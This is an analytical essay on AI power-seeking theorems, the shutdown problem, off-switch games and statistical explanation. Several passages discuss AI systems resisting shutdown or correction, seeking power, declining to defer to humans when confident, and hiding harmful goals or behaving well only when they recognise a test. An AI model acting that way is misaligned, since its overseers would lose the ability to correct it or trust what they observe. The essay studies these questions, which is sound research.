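Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, questions the assumption that every goal that fits past experience is equally likely. He asks the reader to imagine coming across someone's pet albino snake, unattended. Most people would walk away, although they have never been in this situation and could also steal the snake, kill it or use it to frighten children. They have learned from other cases that stealing is wrong. If the assumption were true, the chance of walking away would be at most one half, and it would fall with each further thing one could do with a snake. Thorstad argues that current AI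 systems also form general concepts, such as theft, and apply them to new cases, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. He expects models to generalize in the same way about requests to shut down, especially when the request is urgent and comes with good reasons.

This reply is a strong argument against assuming equal chances, and Belrose and Pope's example of the network that learned addition supports it. The reply is a weaker reason to expect good behaviour. An AI may have a good concept of theft, or of a shutdown request, and still not have learned to care about it in the way its developers hoped. The agent in the video game generalised too, but it learned to go to the end of the level. Thorstad accepts that performance in new situations is imperfect and that training may include too little experience of shutdown requests, and denies only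 that Krakovna and Kramar's theorem is evidence for this.

Thorstad is right about that. Krakovna and Kramar do answer his complaint that rearranged goals have no connection to the AI, because they say which other goals it could have ended up with and why training wouldn't have ruled them out. But his question was whether the AI could *easily* have had those goals, and they answer by assuming that each was as likely as the one it has. Without that assumption, the theorem still gives the proportion of compatible goals that favour staying on, but not the probability that a trained AI has one of them.

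Counting the compatible goals also doesn't measure how close each one is to the AI's actual goal. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) addresses a question nearer to Thorstad's. It starts with an agent that doesn't resist shutdown and examines how fragile that behaviour is. If a small change to the agent would make it resist, then it could easily have been an agent that resists, even if most goals compatible with its training favour shutting down.

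## The view that the AI's situation explains its behaviour

A defender of the power-seeking theorems can reply that the theorems depend less on people's beliefs than they seem to. The fork has one outcome on the left and two on the right, whatever the AI wants and whatever anyone believes about it. If this layout makes going right the best move for most goals, perhaps the AI's situation can explain its behaviour without the observer's credences.

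Turner's own work moved in this direction. His early theorems concerned an observer who was maximally uncertain about an AI's objective. By his account, the later ones hold for most beliefs an observer could have, and they also apply when the observer knows the reward function exactly. The change mattered because POWER is very sensitive to the goal distribution. If the distribution puts all its weight on the goal of being shut down, the shutdown state has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore looked for a way to show that shutdown offers less power without relying on a particular distribution.

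### Shuffling the rewards

Suppose the AI at the fork cares only about where it ends up, and its goal assigns the rewards 3, 2 and 1 to the three outcomes in one of the six possible orders.

| Reward for A | Reward for B | Reward for C | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | left |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | left |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | right |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | right |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | right |

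Four of the six orders favour going right. Turner and colleagues call the set of all rearrangements of a goal its *orbit*, so the table shows the orbit of the goal (3, 2, 1), counting only final outcomes. This result doesn't require assigning any probabilities.

The general argument pairs goals by swapping rewards. If a goal favours going left, A has a higher reward than both B and C. Swapping the rewards of A and B moves the highest reward to the right, so the new goal favours going right. Repeating the swap restores the original goal, so two different goals can't turn into the same one. Each goal in the orbit that favours left is therefore paired with a different goal that favours right. This means that goals favouring left can never outnumber those favouring right, but the reverse can happen because some goals that favour right have no partner that favours left. For example, if C has the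 highest reward, it still does after the swap.

Turner and colleagues apply the same shuffling to beliefs. Suppose an observer has a credence of 80% that the AI wants A, 10% that it wants B and 10% that it wants C. This observer expects the AI to go left. The orbit of these credences contains two other distributions, one with 80% on B and one with 80% on C, and under both of them the AI has a 90% chance of going right. The theorems use "most" in the following sense. For every distribution D,

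|{D′ in the orbit of D : right is likelier than left}| ≥ |{D′ in the orbit of D : left is likelier than right}|

where the vertical bars mean "the number of". In this case the numbers are 2 and 1. Turner and colleagues compare it to a vote among the members of the orbit.

An observer with good evidence that the AI wants A has no reason to be troubled that two of the three distributions favour going right, because the evidence counts against those two. The same is true when everyone knows the AI's goal. If the AI is certain to want A, the orbit contains that goal and the corresponding goals for B and C. Two of these three goals favour going right, but the AI goes left. The theorem applies to a single known reward function only in the sense that it counts that function's rearrangements.

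### When the swap works

One side must have more options, and the options on the two sides must also match. Turner and colleagues define this match using each policy's *visit distribution*, which records how much time the policy leads the AI to spend in each state, with later steps discounted.

Suppose an AI has to choose between a narrow path and a broad one. At every discount rate, at least as many rearrangements of any goal favour the broad path as favour the narrow one if two conditions hold:

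- By swapping pairs of states, one can turn every visit distribution available on the narrow path into one available on the broad path.
- The AI can reach the states along these paths only by taking one of the two paths now.

The theorem also assumes that there are finitely many states, that the AI always knows which state it is in, and that it follows an optimal policy.

The fork doesn't meet the first condition. The AI reaches A after one step but needs two steps to reach B or C, so no swap turns an arrival at A into an equally early arrival at B. This matters if the AI is impatient. Suppose the junction gives no reward and the discount rate is 0.5. In the two orders that give A a reward of 2, going left is worth 2 and going right is worth 1.5, so the AI goes left. At this rate, it goes right in two of the six orders. The AI goes right in all four orders marked "right" in the table only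 if the discount rate is above 2/3.

Another of Turner and colleagues' theorems covers AIs that maximise their average reward per step over an endless future. A short delay doesn't change this average, which depends only on the states the AI ends up staying in, or cycling through, forever. Most rearrangements favour the broad path's long-run destinations if these include a copy of the narrow path's destinations and neither group shares any states with destinations elsewhere. The fork meets both conditions.

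An AI of this kind therefore tends not to end up in any one resting place when there are others, and permanent shutdown is one such place. Turner and colleagues illustrate the result with a moment in the video game Pac-Man when turning left means immediate death and the other directions lead to thousands of possible endings. Most rearrangements of any goal favour staying alive, even though most of those goals look nothing like the game's scoring system.

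### Counting every rearrangement equally

Four in six is a probability only if the six orders are equally likely. Suppose developers train many AIs to reach A, and 90% of them acquire one of the two goals that rank A highest. Then 90% of the AIs go left, even though four of the six possible orders favour going right.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote. Their "most" counts each member of an orbit once, and they note that people may be more likely to specify some members than others. They add that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find. So the symmetry argument doesn't need an observer's credences as long as it is only a claim about rearrangements, but predicting what a real AI will probably do requires some way to weight the members of an orbit.

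Turner tried to loosen the assumption of equal weights by supposing that simpler goals are likelier. Adding a short instruction to a program that specifies a goal can make it specify the swapped goal. If each additional bit of program halves a goal's probability and the instruction takes k bits, the goals that favour seeking power have at least 1/2ᵏ as much probability in total as the goals that don't. This bound is weak, since with k = 10 it guarantees power-seeking goals only about a thousandth of the probability of the others. Turner suspected the true ratio was far higher, because many different swaps would work and there are other ways to specify a power-seeking goal, but he didn't prove it.

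### Dreamland and the number of states

Equal counting also makes the result depend on the number of states, so Dreamland is a problem for it. Thorstad's developers replace shutdown with Dreamland, a network of harmless states. Once Dreamland contains a copy of everything the AI could do in either room, it becomes the broad path.

A developer could alter the fork in the same way by replacing A with 100 harmless variants and letting an AI that goes left choose among them. B and C stay as they were, so there are now 102 outcomes. If each is equally likely to be the AI's favourite, the probability that the AI goes left rises from 33% to 98%.

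If the AI sees the 100 variants as much alike, as Thorstad is inclined to think a sophisticated AI would, it gives them all about the same reward. Rearrangements that give one variant a 3 and another a 1 then no longer represent goals the AI might have, so any shuffle of the rewards has to treat the 100 variants as a single outcome. That leaves only three things to shuffle, and the probability of going left falls back to one third.

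The same reasoning applies to the original results. Thousands of endings outweigh one immediate death in Pac-Man only for a player that cares about the differences between those endings. A player that cares only whether Pac-Man dies now or later has two outcomes to rank, and one of the two rankings puts dying now first. The right way to count therefore depends on which differences the AI cares about, which is a fact about its goals, not just its surroundings.

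Turner had faced a similar complaint about the diagrams used in this research. *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics* quotes a critic who argued that POWER depends on arbitrary modelling choices unless the reward distribution is well chosen. One such choice would turn the diagram into a tree with the same number of branches at every point, giving all states equal POWER. Another version of the complaint is that a single state in a diagram could really be a million states that look alike to us. Turner once accepted this, but he rejects it in *MDPs are not subjective*, arguing that the agent's architecture and the dynamics of its task together determine the correct model.

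This is a good answer to someone who only splits one state into two on a diagram. If the AI's inputs are identical in both, the split shouldn't change a prediction about what the AI will do. But Thorstad's developers build the extra states, and the AI can tell them apart. Its architecture and task need not determine whether those differences matter to its goals.

### Choices that favour power whatever the goal

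Weights aren't needed if every possible goal favours the same choice. Tarsney identifies conditions under which this happens. He represents an AI's situation as a decision tree in which choices and chance events lead to one of a finite number of final outcomes. Each strategy gives each outcome a probability, and he calls these probabilities together a *lottery*. An AI has more power in positions where it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney assumes that the AI maximises expected utility, but unlike Turner and colleagues, he doesn't assume that its utility is a sum of rewards collected over time.

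His Proposition 1 is about positions where one set of lotteries includes everything in another set and more. The fork would be such a case if the junction offered A as well as B and C. An AI that wants B or C would go right, and an AI that wants A could get it either way. If each outcome has a one in three chance of being the AI's favourite, and the AI tosses a coin when it is indifferent, it goes right with probability 5/6.

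Tarsney proves that the AI is more likely to choose the more powerful position under every distribution that meets his three conditions on "randomly generated" goals. The more powerful position can never be worse, since the AI could use it to do whatever the less powerful one allows. And for any lottery that only the more powerful position offers, some goal ranks that lottery above everything the less powerful position offers. Goals that differ slightly from this one do too. Under Tarsney's conditions, no distribution can rule out a whole region of goals, so these goals together have a positive probability, which is enough to make the more powerful position the more likely choice.

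Proposition 2 is stronger. It applies when one position's lotteries lie strictly inside the other's, with room to improve in every direction. Suppose going left gives outcomes A, B and C a one in three chance each. Going right lets the AI raise the chance of any one outcome to 40%, leaving 30% for each of the other two. An AI with rewards of 3, 2 and 1 has an expected reward of 2 on the left and 2.1 on the right. The expected rewards are the same if the order of the rewards changes, because the AI can still raise the chance of its favourite.

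The proof generalises this example. The larger position leaves room around the best lottery available in the smaller one, so the AI can shift a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. This makes the AI better off unless it is indifferent between all the outcomes, so every AI that isn't indifferent goes right.

In such a case the prediction stays the same however the observer distributes credences over the AI's goals. This is the most successful version of the view that the AI's situation explains its behaviour, although whether it explains why one particular AI went right is a separate question. The prediction still depends on facts about the AI, which must maximise expected utility and care about outcomes rather than how it brings them about. Tarsney concedes that an AI with a strong enough aversion to seeking power might turn down the more powerful option,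 in which case the prediction would no longer be certain.

Gallow has complained that some definitions make it a tautology that power is useful, for example if power means being able to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up. Tarsney replies that his results, though elementary, also imply that an AI may give something up to gain power. In the example above, suppose going right carries a risk p of leaving the AI with its worst outcome, which is worth 1. Going right is then worth 2.1(1−p) + p, which is more than 2 as long as p is below about 9%. If the junction gave the AI complete control over the outcome, the AI would accept a risk of up to 50%.

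How much risk an AI will accept depends on its goal. An AI that values A and B at 1 and C at 0 would accept a risk of at most 33% for complete control, because the random draw on the left already gives it a two in three chance of success. So the situation can determine which option is better when gaining power carries no risk, but when there is a risk, the AI's actual goal determines how much of it the AI will accept.

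### How often real choices look like this

Tarsney says that real options will "rarely if ever" stand in either of these relations, because most choices open up some possibilities and close off others. In the ordinary fork, for example, going right gives the AI two outcomes to choose from but rules out A, so neither side includes the other. In Thorstad's eight-state environment, staying on doesn't include everything that shutdown offers, because the AI can't shut itself down once it has entered a room. An AI that chooses shutdown there is therefore not a counterexample to Tarsney's propositions.

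Tarsney still thinks they offer some support for familiar claims about survival, information and resources. If an AI could produce the same results by surviving and doing nothing as by being destroyed, survival would take away none of its options. Free information can't reduce its options either, since it could always ignore what it learned. Resources such as money or computing power may help with almost any aim. He admits that each of these arguments involves some idealisation. For instance, surviving and doing nothing might not have quite the same effects as being destroyed if people respond differently to an AI that is still running.

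Like Turner and colleagues, Tarsney also considers comparisons in which one set of options includes the other only after outcomes are swapped. These cover more cases but support weaker conclusions. Suppose going up gives a 1/2 chance of outcome 1, a 1/3 chance of outcome 2 and a 1/6 chance of outcome 3. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries, one with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and the other with chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The first is the upper lottery with outcomes 1 and 2 swapped, so the second makes going down the larger set of options. But an AI that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes up, and an AI with the opposite preference goes down. Both preferences are equally likely under Tarsney's conditions, so the additional option makes neither direction more likely. He proves a stronger result for cases where the swapped options lie strictly inside the larger set, but even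 there the AI's goal can favour the smaller one. He also shows that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict the AI's choices without more information about its goals.

Tarsney expects the propositions to be more informative about AIs that could gain *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, since no position is better for any goal. Absolute power is almost certainly unattainable, but expected utility changes smoothly as an AI's options change, so the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty would be almost as attractive. Most AIs that maximise expected utility would find it tempting unless they could already expect a very good result without it or pursuing it had very serious drawbacks. Tarsney thinks the convergence results may tell us relatively little about a world with many powerful actors, where nobody can come close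 to such control and attempts to gain power are risky.

More power for an AI needn't mean less for people. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like the same toppings and would each go along with anyone else's suggestion, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents have reason to compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to one another. Thorstad makes a related point about POWER, which an agent could seek in order to benefit humanity or save the whales. To infer a threat from either kind of power, we would need to know something about what the AI wants and how it would respond to opposition.

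### Agents that don't choose the best option

All these results assume that the AI reliably chooses the best available option. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops this assumption. It considers any procedure that takes a setting θ (theta), such as a reward function, and produces a decision. The procedure is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if a single rearrangement turns every setting that makes the first set more likely than the second into one that makes the second more likely.

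Retargetability is enough to repeat the swap argument. If n different rearrangements work, and they never produce the same new setting twice, then at least n times as many settings in each orbit favour the second set as favour the first. When the AI cares only about final outcomes, the ordinary fork has two such rearrangements, because A can swap with B or with C. So at least twice as many goals must favour going right as going left, which matches the four and two in the table.

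The procedure doesn't have to be sensible. An AI at the fork that always aimed for its *lowest*-ranked outcome would also go right in four of the six orders. An AI that picked a final outcome at random would go right two times in three under every order. It would do so only because there are more outcomes on that side, without valuing its options or having any use for power. The theorem doesn't apply to a procedure that always picks A, whatever the setting, because that procedure isn't retargetable.

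Turner and Tadepalli use the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* to connect this to training. The player must explore a series of dangerous rooms and collect items such as keys and swords. The learning algorithm DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room, so changing the rewards for the items can't train it to go elsewhere. But if an algorithm that could explore the next three rooms learned to stay in the first room for a key, swapping the rewards for keys and swords would train it to leave and fetch a sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable learning algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and will therefore tend to produce agents that seek power under most reward settings.

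The player starts the game with five possible actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. Suppose every other action would lead to the player's death. A procedure that assigns a reward to each action and picks the highest will avoid the ladder under most reward assignments, because there are four other actions. If the procedure assigns rewards to later outcomes instead, it will usually take the ladder, because staying alive leads to far more outcomes. The player's surroundings are the same in both cases, but the tendencies are opposite because the procedures rank different things. An account of the behaviour therefore has to include how the AI makes decisions.

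The extended theorem still has the problem of weights, because "most settings" counts each setting in an orbit equally. Turner and Tadepalli allow for some settings to be unavailable, but the swapped versions must be among those that remain. If developers could restrict training to settings that rank A highest, no swap would be permitted, and the theorem would not imply a tendency to go right.

### Turner's reservations

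Turner originally drew strong conclusions from this work. In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he wrote that the theorems suggest an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction", since most goals conflict with ours. He also predicted that most objectives people could formally specify would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world.

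Turner later came to believe that he had misunderstood what reward does. The theorems treat a reward function as the goal that an AI pursues. During training, however, reward determines how the learning algorithm adjusts the AI's network. It strengthens some behaviours and weakens others, but the resulting system needn't aim at reward, or at whatever the reward function was supposed to represent. Counting reward functions therefore doesn't tell us how many trained AIs will have a given kind of goal. Turner and Tadepalli had already made a version of this point in a footnote. Turner also added a warning to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an early presentation of the results, saying that he expected it to "harm your alignment research intuitions" unless the reader had absorbed the distinction.

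Turner's other doubt is about optimal policies. Another researcher had argued that the best possible policy in anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and require infinite computing power, so studying it could mislead people about real systems. Turner replied that one should understand the simple case first. He later wrote that the critic had been right and that ignoring the criticism had made his work much less useful. By 2024 he no longer endorsed his blog post explaining the symmetry argument, though he still considered its technical explanations correct and objected mainly to its speculation about real AI.

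Turner thought the theorems might still reveal something interesting about an AI that ranks outcomes internally and plans accordingly. For such an AI, the relevant rearrangements would be those of its own ranking, expressed in the categories it uses to plan. Identifying those categories would require studying the AI as well as its environment.

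## When uncertainty does affect what an AI does

At the fork, the observer's credences have no effect on the AI because nobody acts on them. Probabilities about an AI's goal can affect its behaviour if the AI uses them in its reasoning, or if people act on them in ways that change the AI or its situation.

### An AI that doesn't yet know what it wants

Suppose the AI at the fork has to bring about whichever outcome its user names, and the user's message will arrive just after its first move. The AI thinks the user is equally likely to name A, B or C. If it goes left, it can only reach A, so its probability of success is 1/3. If it goes right, it can read the message at the junction and then choose between B and C, so its probability of success is 2/3. It therefore goes right, to keep both B and C available until it knows which outcome the user wants.

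These numbers match the POWER of A and of the junction in the original example. In that example, an observer averaged over the possible goals, and an AI that wanted A went left regardless. Here the AI does the averaging and acts on the result. If it came to believe that the user had a 60% chance of naming A, going left would be worth 0.6 and going right 0.4, so it would go left. If an observer changed their own credences in the same way, that would not affect what the AI does.

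The AI also has to learn what it wants at the right time.

| When the AI learns which outcome it wants | Value of going left | Value of going right | First move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before its first move | 1 if it wants A, otherwise 0 | 1 if it wants B or C, otherwise 0 | towards the outcome it wants |
| At the junction or at A | 1/3 | 2/3 | right |
| Never | 1/3 | 1/3 | either |

*The Off-Switch Game* states the general rule behind the last row. An AI that can't learn more about its rewards can ignore its uncertainty and treat each state as if it gave its average reward. But an AI that expects the message at the junction would go right even with a 40% chance of breaking down on the way, because its chance of success would still be 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4.

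Someone who insists that an AI acts only on its actual goal can accept all this. The AI is certain from the start that its goal is to do what the user asks. It is uncertain about what the user will ask, and that uncertainty affects its actions because they depend on its beliefs as well as its goal.

### Flexibility and primary goods

Economists have studied this kind of reasoning for decades. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered people who choose a set of options now and pick one from it later. Someone with a preference for flexibility regards a set as at least as good as any of its subsets, and may strictly prefer two sets combined to either one alone. Kreps proved that such a person chooses as if uncertain about their future tastes.

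An AI that knows it wants B has no reason to prefer a choice between B and C to a guarantee of B. If it is undecided and will learn later which it wants, the choice is worth 1 and either guarantee is worth 1/2. If an AI gives something up to keep the extra option, that is some evidence that it is uncertain about what it will want. It isn't proof, because Kreps's result shows only that the person chooses *as if* uncertain, and an AI that training had taught to like having options might make the same choices. Going right at the ordinary fork is much weaker evidence, because an AI that knows it wants B does that too.

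The political philosopher John Rawls made ignorance of one's own aims central to his theory of justice. He imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their class, their talents or their ideas of what is worth pursuing in life, which Rawls calls "their conceptions of the good" in *Justice as Fairness*. They can still want what Rawls called primary goods, such as rights, income and wealth, which are useful for many aims. Kis notes in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance* that the only relevant thing these people know about their preferences is that they would all rather have more primary goods than less.

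Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* lists primary goods among several earlier philosophical versions of Bostrom's idea. The comparison is apt, but primary goods can be understood in two ways. They may be things people want whatever their aims are, which is a claim about people who know their aims. They are also things people choose *because* they don't know their aims, which is how the AI waiting for its message reasons. Someone who learns they will be a monk sworn to poverty loses the second reason to want wealth, and may never have had the first.

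According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls thought the people behind the veil would agree on equal basic rights, fair opportunities and a guaranteed minimum of all-purpose means for everyone, rather than try to seize as much as they can. Because they are choosing rules for a whole society without knowing their own place in it, they have to protect everyone to protect themselves.

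### Whose ignorance is it?

Borrowing a phrase from Rawls, Turner describes POWER as power considered from behind a "veil of ignorance" about the reward function. Rawls puts the people who make the choice behind the veil, but in Turner's calculation, the person doing the averaging is behind it.

Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, measured POWER in simulated mazes. To introduce the measure, Harris asks readers to imagine being "an agent who doesn't know what its goal is" but who will have one later. Such a person would save money, make contacts and learn widely useful things. This thought experiment fits the measure, because the POWER of a state is what its future is worth, after scaling, to an agent that will learn its goal on arriving there. But the agents in the simulations were never in that position. Each had a particular reward function, and Harris says in a footnote that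 this function, together with the other known constraints on the agent, almost always explains its actions completely.

The two kinds of agent may also behave differently later on. Harris suggests that an AI devoted to paperclips would first accumulate POWER and then use it up, leaving itself fewer and fewer options if its goal changed. An AI that was certain its goal wouldn't change would lose nothing by this, but one that expected a different goal next year would have a reason to stop before using it all.

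Thorstad sometimes attributes the credences about reward to the agent itself when he restates the theorems. That fits poorly with his objection to them. His shutdown-seeking AI can ignore rearrangements of its values because it knows what its values are. If it thought one of the rearrangements might be correct, and expected to find out after its first move, it would have to take them into account.

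Tarsney separates the observer's uncertainty from the agent's by assuming that the agents are certain their utilities will not change. An agent that chooses a position with more options is therefore not preparing for a change of mind. It may still be uncertain about the effects of its actions, so information can be useful to it.

### Uncertainty that leads an AI to defer

An AI that is unsure of its goal has a reason to learn more before committing itself, but learning needn't involve gaining power. In the off-switch game, the robot learns from a human's decision, so it has to let the human decide.

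The robot wants to do what is best for the human but doesn't know exactly what that is. It is considering some action, and gives it a 0.6 chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 0.4 chance of being worth −10. It has three options:

- Acting at once, without the human's approval, is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring means proposing the action and letting the human either approve it or switch the robot off. If the human knows what the action is worth, this is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

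The robot defers because the human will block the action if it is harmful and allow it if it is good. *The Off-Switch Game* proves that deferring to a human who always decides correctly is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. An outside observer who knows that the action is worth +10 should still expect the robot to defer, since the robot doesn't know this.

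The result changes if the human makes mistakes. Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 6 − 10*e*, so it beats acting at once only if *e* is below 0.4. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, the limit falls to 0.05. When the stakes are equal, as here, the robot defers only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot's own best guess. A robot that is certain won't defer to a human who might make a mistake. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so offering the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

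Designers can't fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want isn't much use. They can at least avoid making it overconfident. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* concludes that developers shouldn't build AI systems on machine-learning models that don't account for uncertainty.

The original model also assumes that the robot can learn what the human wants only from the human's decision. If the robot could learn the same thing elsewhere, it would have less reason to leave the decision to the human. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends both on where information is available and on how well the AI judges its own uncertainty. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) proves that an AI with information the human lacks may have a reason not to defer even to a perfectly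 rational human, although it can always defer without loss if the human sees everything it sees.

### Why deference isn't guaranteed

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth criticizes the claim that such an AI would always defer. He argues that an AI may not value learning, and that even if it does, it may misread what the human wants.

The off-switch result resembles the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that an agent should never expect free information to make its decisions worse. The theorem applies to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain that they will update their beliefs by the rules of probability. Neth points out that designers might prefer an AI that gives extra weight to the worst possible outcomes. Such an AI can have reason to avoid evidence that might mislead it. Exact updating also takes too much computation in general, and a sufficiently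 advanced AI would probably realise that its own updating might go wrong. If it gives this any probability at all, there will be some situation in which it expects to do better by refusing free information.

Neth illustrates the problem of misreading with an assistant that is deciding whether to book a hotel. The assistant thinks the booking's value to its user is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking at once has an expected value of 40, while asking first has one of 40.5 if the assistant is sure to understand the answer. But if it has a 2% chance of mistaking a "yes" for a "no" or vice versa, the expected value of asking falls to about 39.7, so the assistant should book without asking.

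Neth is right that deference isn't guaranteed, but that doesn't mean an AI would often refuse to defer. In the example with values of +10 and −10, a 2% chance of mishearing lowers the value of deferring only from 6 to 5.8, which is still far above the 2 that the robot expects from acting at once. The incentive to defer is most easily lost when the AI is already confident it knows what people want.

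*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes scenarios in which errors in an AI's model of its rewards remove its incentive to follow shutdown instructions. For example, if the model gives no chance of an action being harmful, the AI has nothing to learn from a human's objection to it. Carey recommends looking for systems that would accept shutdown under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified component works correctly. Even a well-designed AI will tend to become more confident as it learns, which weakens its reason to defer. This does little harm if it has learned what people want. If it hasn't, people may need to shut it down when it is least likely to comply.

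### When people act on their doubts

An observer's uncertainty can also affect an AI by changing what the observer does. People who are unsure what an AI wants may test it, retrain it or restrict what it can do. They often have to act without knowing whether their doubts are justified because, as Tarsney says, it may be hard to be confident before deployment that training has given an AI the right goals.

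A simple case is the barrier across the right-hand path, which was worth buying if the developer's credence that the AI would go right was above 1/6. Suppose the AI in fact wants B. A developer with a credence of 2/3 buys the barrier, so the AI can't go right, while a developer with a credence of 1/10 doesn't buy it, and the AI goes right. The AI has the same goal in both cases but behaves differently because of what the developer believed. The credence of 2/3 would have had no effect if the developer hadn't acted on it.

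In this case, the developer put up the barrier because two of the three goals favour going right, so that fact helps to explain why an AI that wants B doesn't go right. The developer forecast that the AI would go right if nothing stopped it, so the forecast isn't shown to be wrong when the AI doesn't go right.

Retraining affects the AI's behaviour by changing its goal. If a developer suspects that the AI wants B and trains it until it wants A, the AI will go left because it wants A. The developer's suspicion is part of why it has that goal.

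Some AIs may also respond to what they believe people suspect. *The Off-Switch Game* assumes that the human can usually observe the robot and learn something about what it may do before deciding whether to switch it off. An AI that understands this has a reason to consider how its behavior looks to people. Thorstad accepts that an AI with harmful goals may have an incentive to hide them, since announcing its plans would do little to help it carry them out. An AI with harmless goals may have an incentive to make them as clear as it can if it expects people's doubts to hinder it.

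In these cases the AI responds to its own beliefs about the observers, which may be mistaken. If it wrongly thinks that its developers distrust it, it may act as it would if they did. If they do distrust it and it does not know, their distrust can affect it only through what they do. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of good goals if the AI may have recognised the test, because an AI with other goals could also have had a reason to behave well.

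## Whether a pattern across possible goals explains a single action

Suppose a developer asks why the AI at the fork went right. The developer may want to know why this AI went right, why most AIs of its kind do, or why people expected it to. This AI went right because its goal was B, which lies to the right. Most AIs of its kind may go right because their training usually gives them the goal of B or C. People expected this one to go right because they thought the three goals equally likely and knew that two of the three outcomes lay to the right.

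The same questions come up outside AI. If a ferry company hires only people who can swim, its hiring policy explains why all its sailors can swim, but not why Ana, one of the sailors, can. Ana can swim because her aunt taught her. A passenger who has heard about the policy has good reason to expect that Ana can swim, even without knowing about her aunt.

Everyone in the debate accepts that probabilities can justify an expectation. They disagree about whether a pattern across possible goals, such as more of them favouring going right than left, can help explain why a particular AI went right. Philosophers of science had already argued about similar questions in medicine, physics and evolutionary biology.

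### Explanations that depend on what people know

It is hard to say how a generalisation that holds only most of the time could explain a single event. The philosopher Carl Hempel (1968), in *Maximal Specificity and Lawlikeness*, showed why with a medical example. Suppose that 90% of people infected with the malaria parasite fall ill, but 95% of people with a certain protective trait don't. For an infected person who has the trait, the first statistic makes illness likely and the second makes it unlikely, though both are true. If such statistics explained what happened, we would have an explanation whether or not the person fell ill. Hempel admitted that this cast serious doubt on whether they explain anything.

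His solution was to use the narrowest group to which we know the person belongs. A wider group will do if we know the probability is the same in all the narrower groups within it. So whether a statistic explains an event depends on what we know at the time.

In *Hempel's Ambiguity*, Coffa (1974) objected that this leaves nothing worth calling an explanation. When a law guarantees an event, we can say what a true explanation would be, and then ask whether we have good evidence that we have found it. Hempel held that statistical explanations exist only relative to a body of knowledge, and that there is no such thing as a true one. Coffa thought it was absurd for Hempel to hold this and still work out a detailed theory of statistical explanation.

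In Coffa's example, most Texans are millionaires, most philosophers are not, and Jones is a Texan philosopher. Someone who knows nothing else about Jones may explain his finances with the statistics for Texan philosophers, but only because they know so little. If they learned that Jones was born at the moment a Chinese mandarin sneezed, and that the rate of wealth was different among Texan philosophers born at such moments, they would have to give up the explanation. Coffa concluded that God might have no explanations of this kind, because "He knows too much". In *Comments on 'Hempel's Ambiguity' by J. Alberto Coffa*, the philosopher Wesley Salmon (1974) agreed, and suspected that Hempel was really treating statistical explanations as defective versions of explanations in which a law guarantees the event.

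The AI at the fork also belongs to many groups. Two thirds of the possible goals favour going right, but perhaps developers trained this AI to reach A, and 90% of the AIs they train that way go left. All AIs that want B go right. Someone who knows that this AI wants B no longer needs the first two figures, which were only substitutes for knowing its goal.

Coffa left room for explanations without certainty. He thought that if some features of the world produce others without guaranteeing them, an account of explanation should describe those features. An AI would have such a feature if its program drew a truly random number and used it to turn the AI right two times in three. The probability of 2/3 would then describe how the AI makes decisions, and even someone who knew everything about the AI beforehand couldn't predict its turn any better. On the Bayesian reading, however, the 2/3 at the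 fork reflects only an observer's ignorance of the AI's goal.

### Milk in coffee

Physicists explain why milk spreads through coffee by considering the possible arrangements of the molecules. Someone looking at the cup can see roughly where the milk is, but not the position and velocity of each molecule. Nearly all the arrangements that fit what they see will develop into an even mixture. If all the arrangements that fit are equally likely, the milk will almost certainly mix.

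The philosopher David Albert says in *Time and Chance* that we can't justify the equal probabilities by saying that we have no reason to favour one arrangement over another. He calls this kind of explanation "completely insane", and asks whether anyone can seriously think that our ignorance of the molecules helps to make the milk dissolve. He argues that probabilities can explain events only if they have something to do with how events turn out, and that we can't learn such probabilities from knowing nothing about a system. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews applies this to an ice cube in warm water. Our ignorance of its molecules changes as the ice melts, but that change can't be enough to explain the melting.

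Albert himself thinks the probabilities describe an empirical fact that could have been otherwise. If we took a large number of cups in the same visible condition, the proportion with any given kind of arrangement would roughly match the standard probability of that kind.

Jaynes would have answered that statistical physics is a form of inference. He could agree that ignorance doesn't make the milk dissolve, because on his view the molecules' positions and motions produce the mixture, and the probabilities only show what someone with limited information should predict. If the prediction failed, they would learn that their information had left out something important. This explains well why people expect the milk to mix. Albert also wants to know why it does mix, in cup after cup, and a rule for reasoning with incomplete information can't guarantee that it will.

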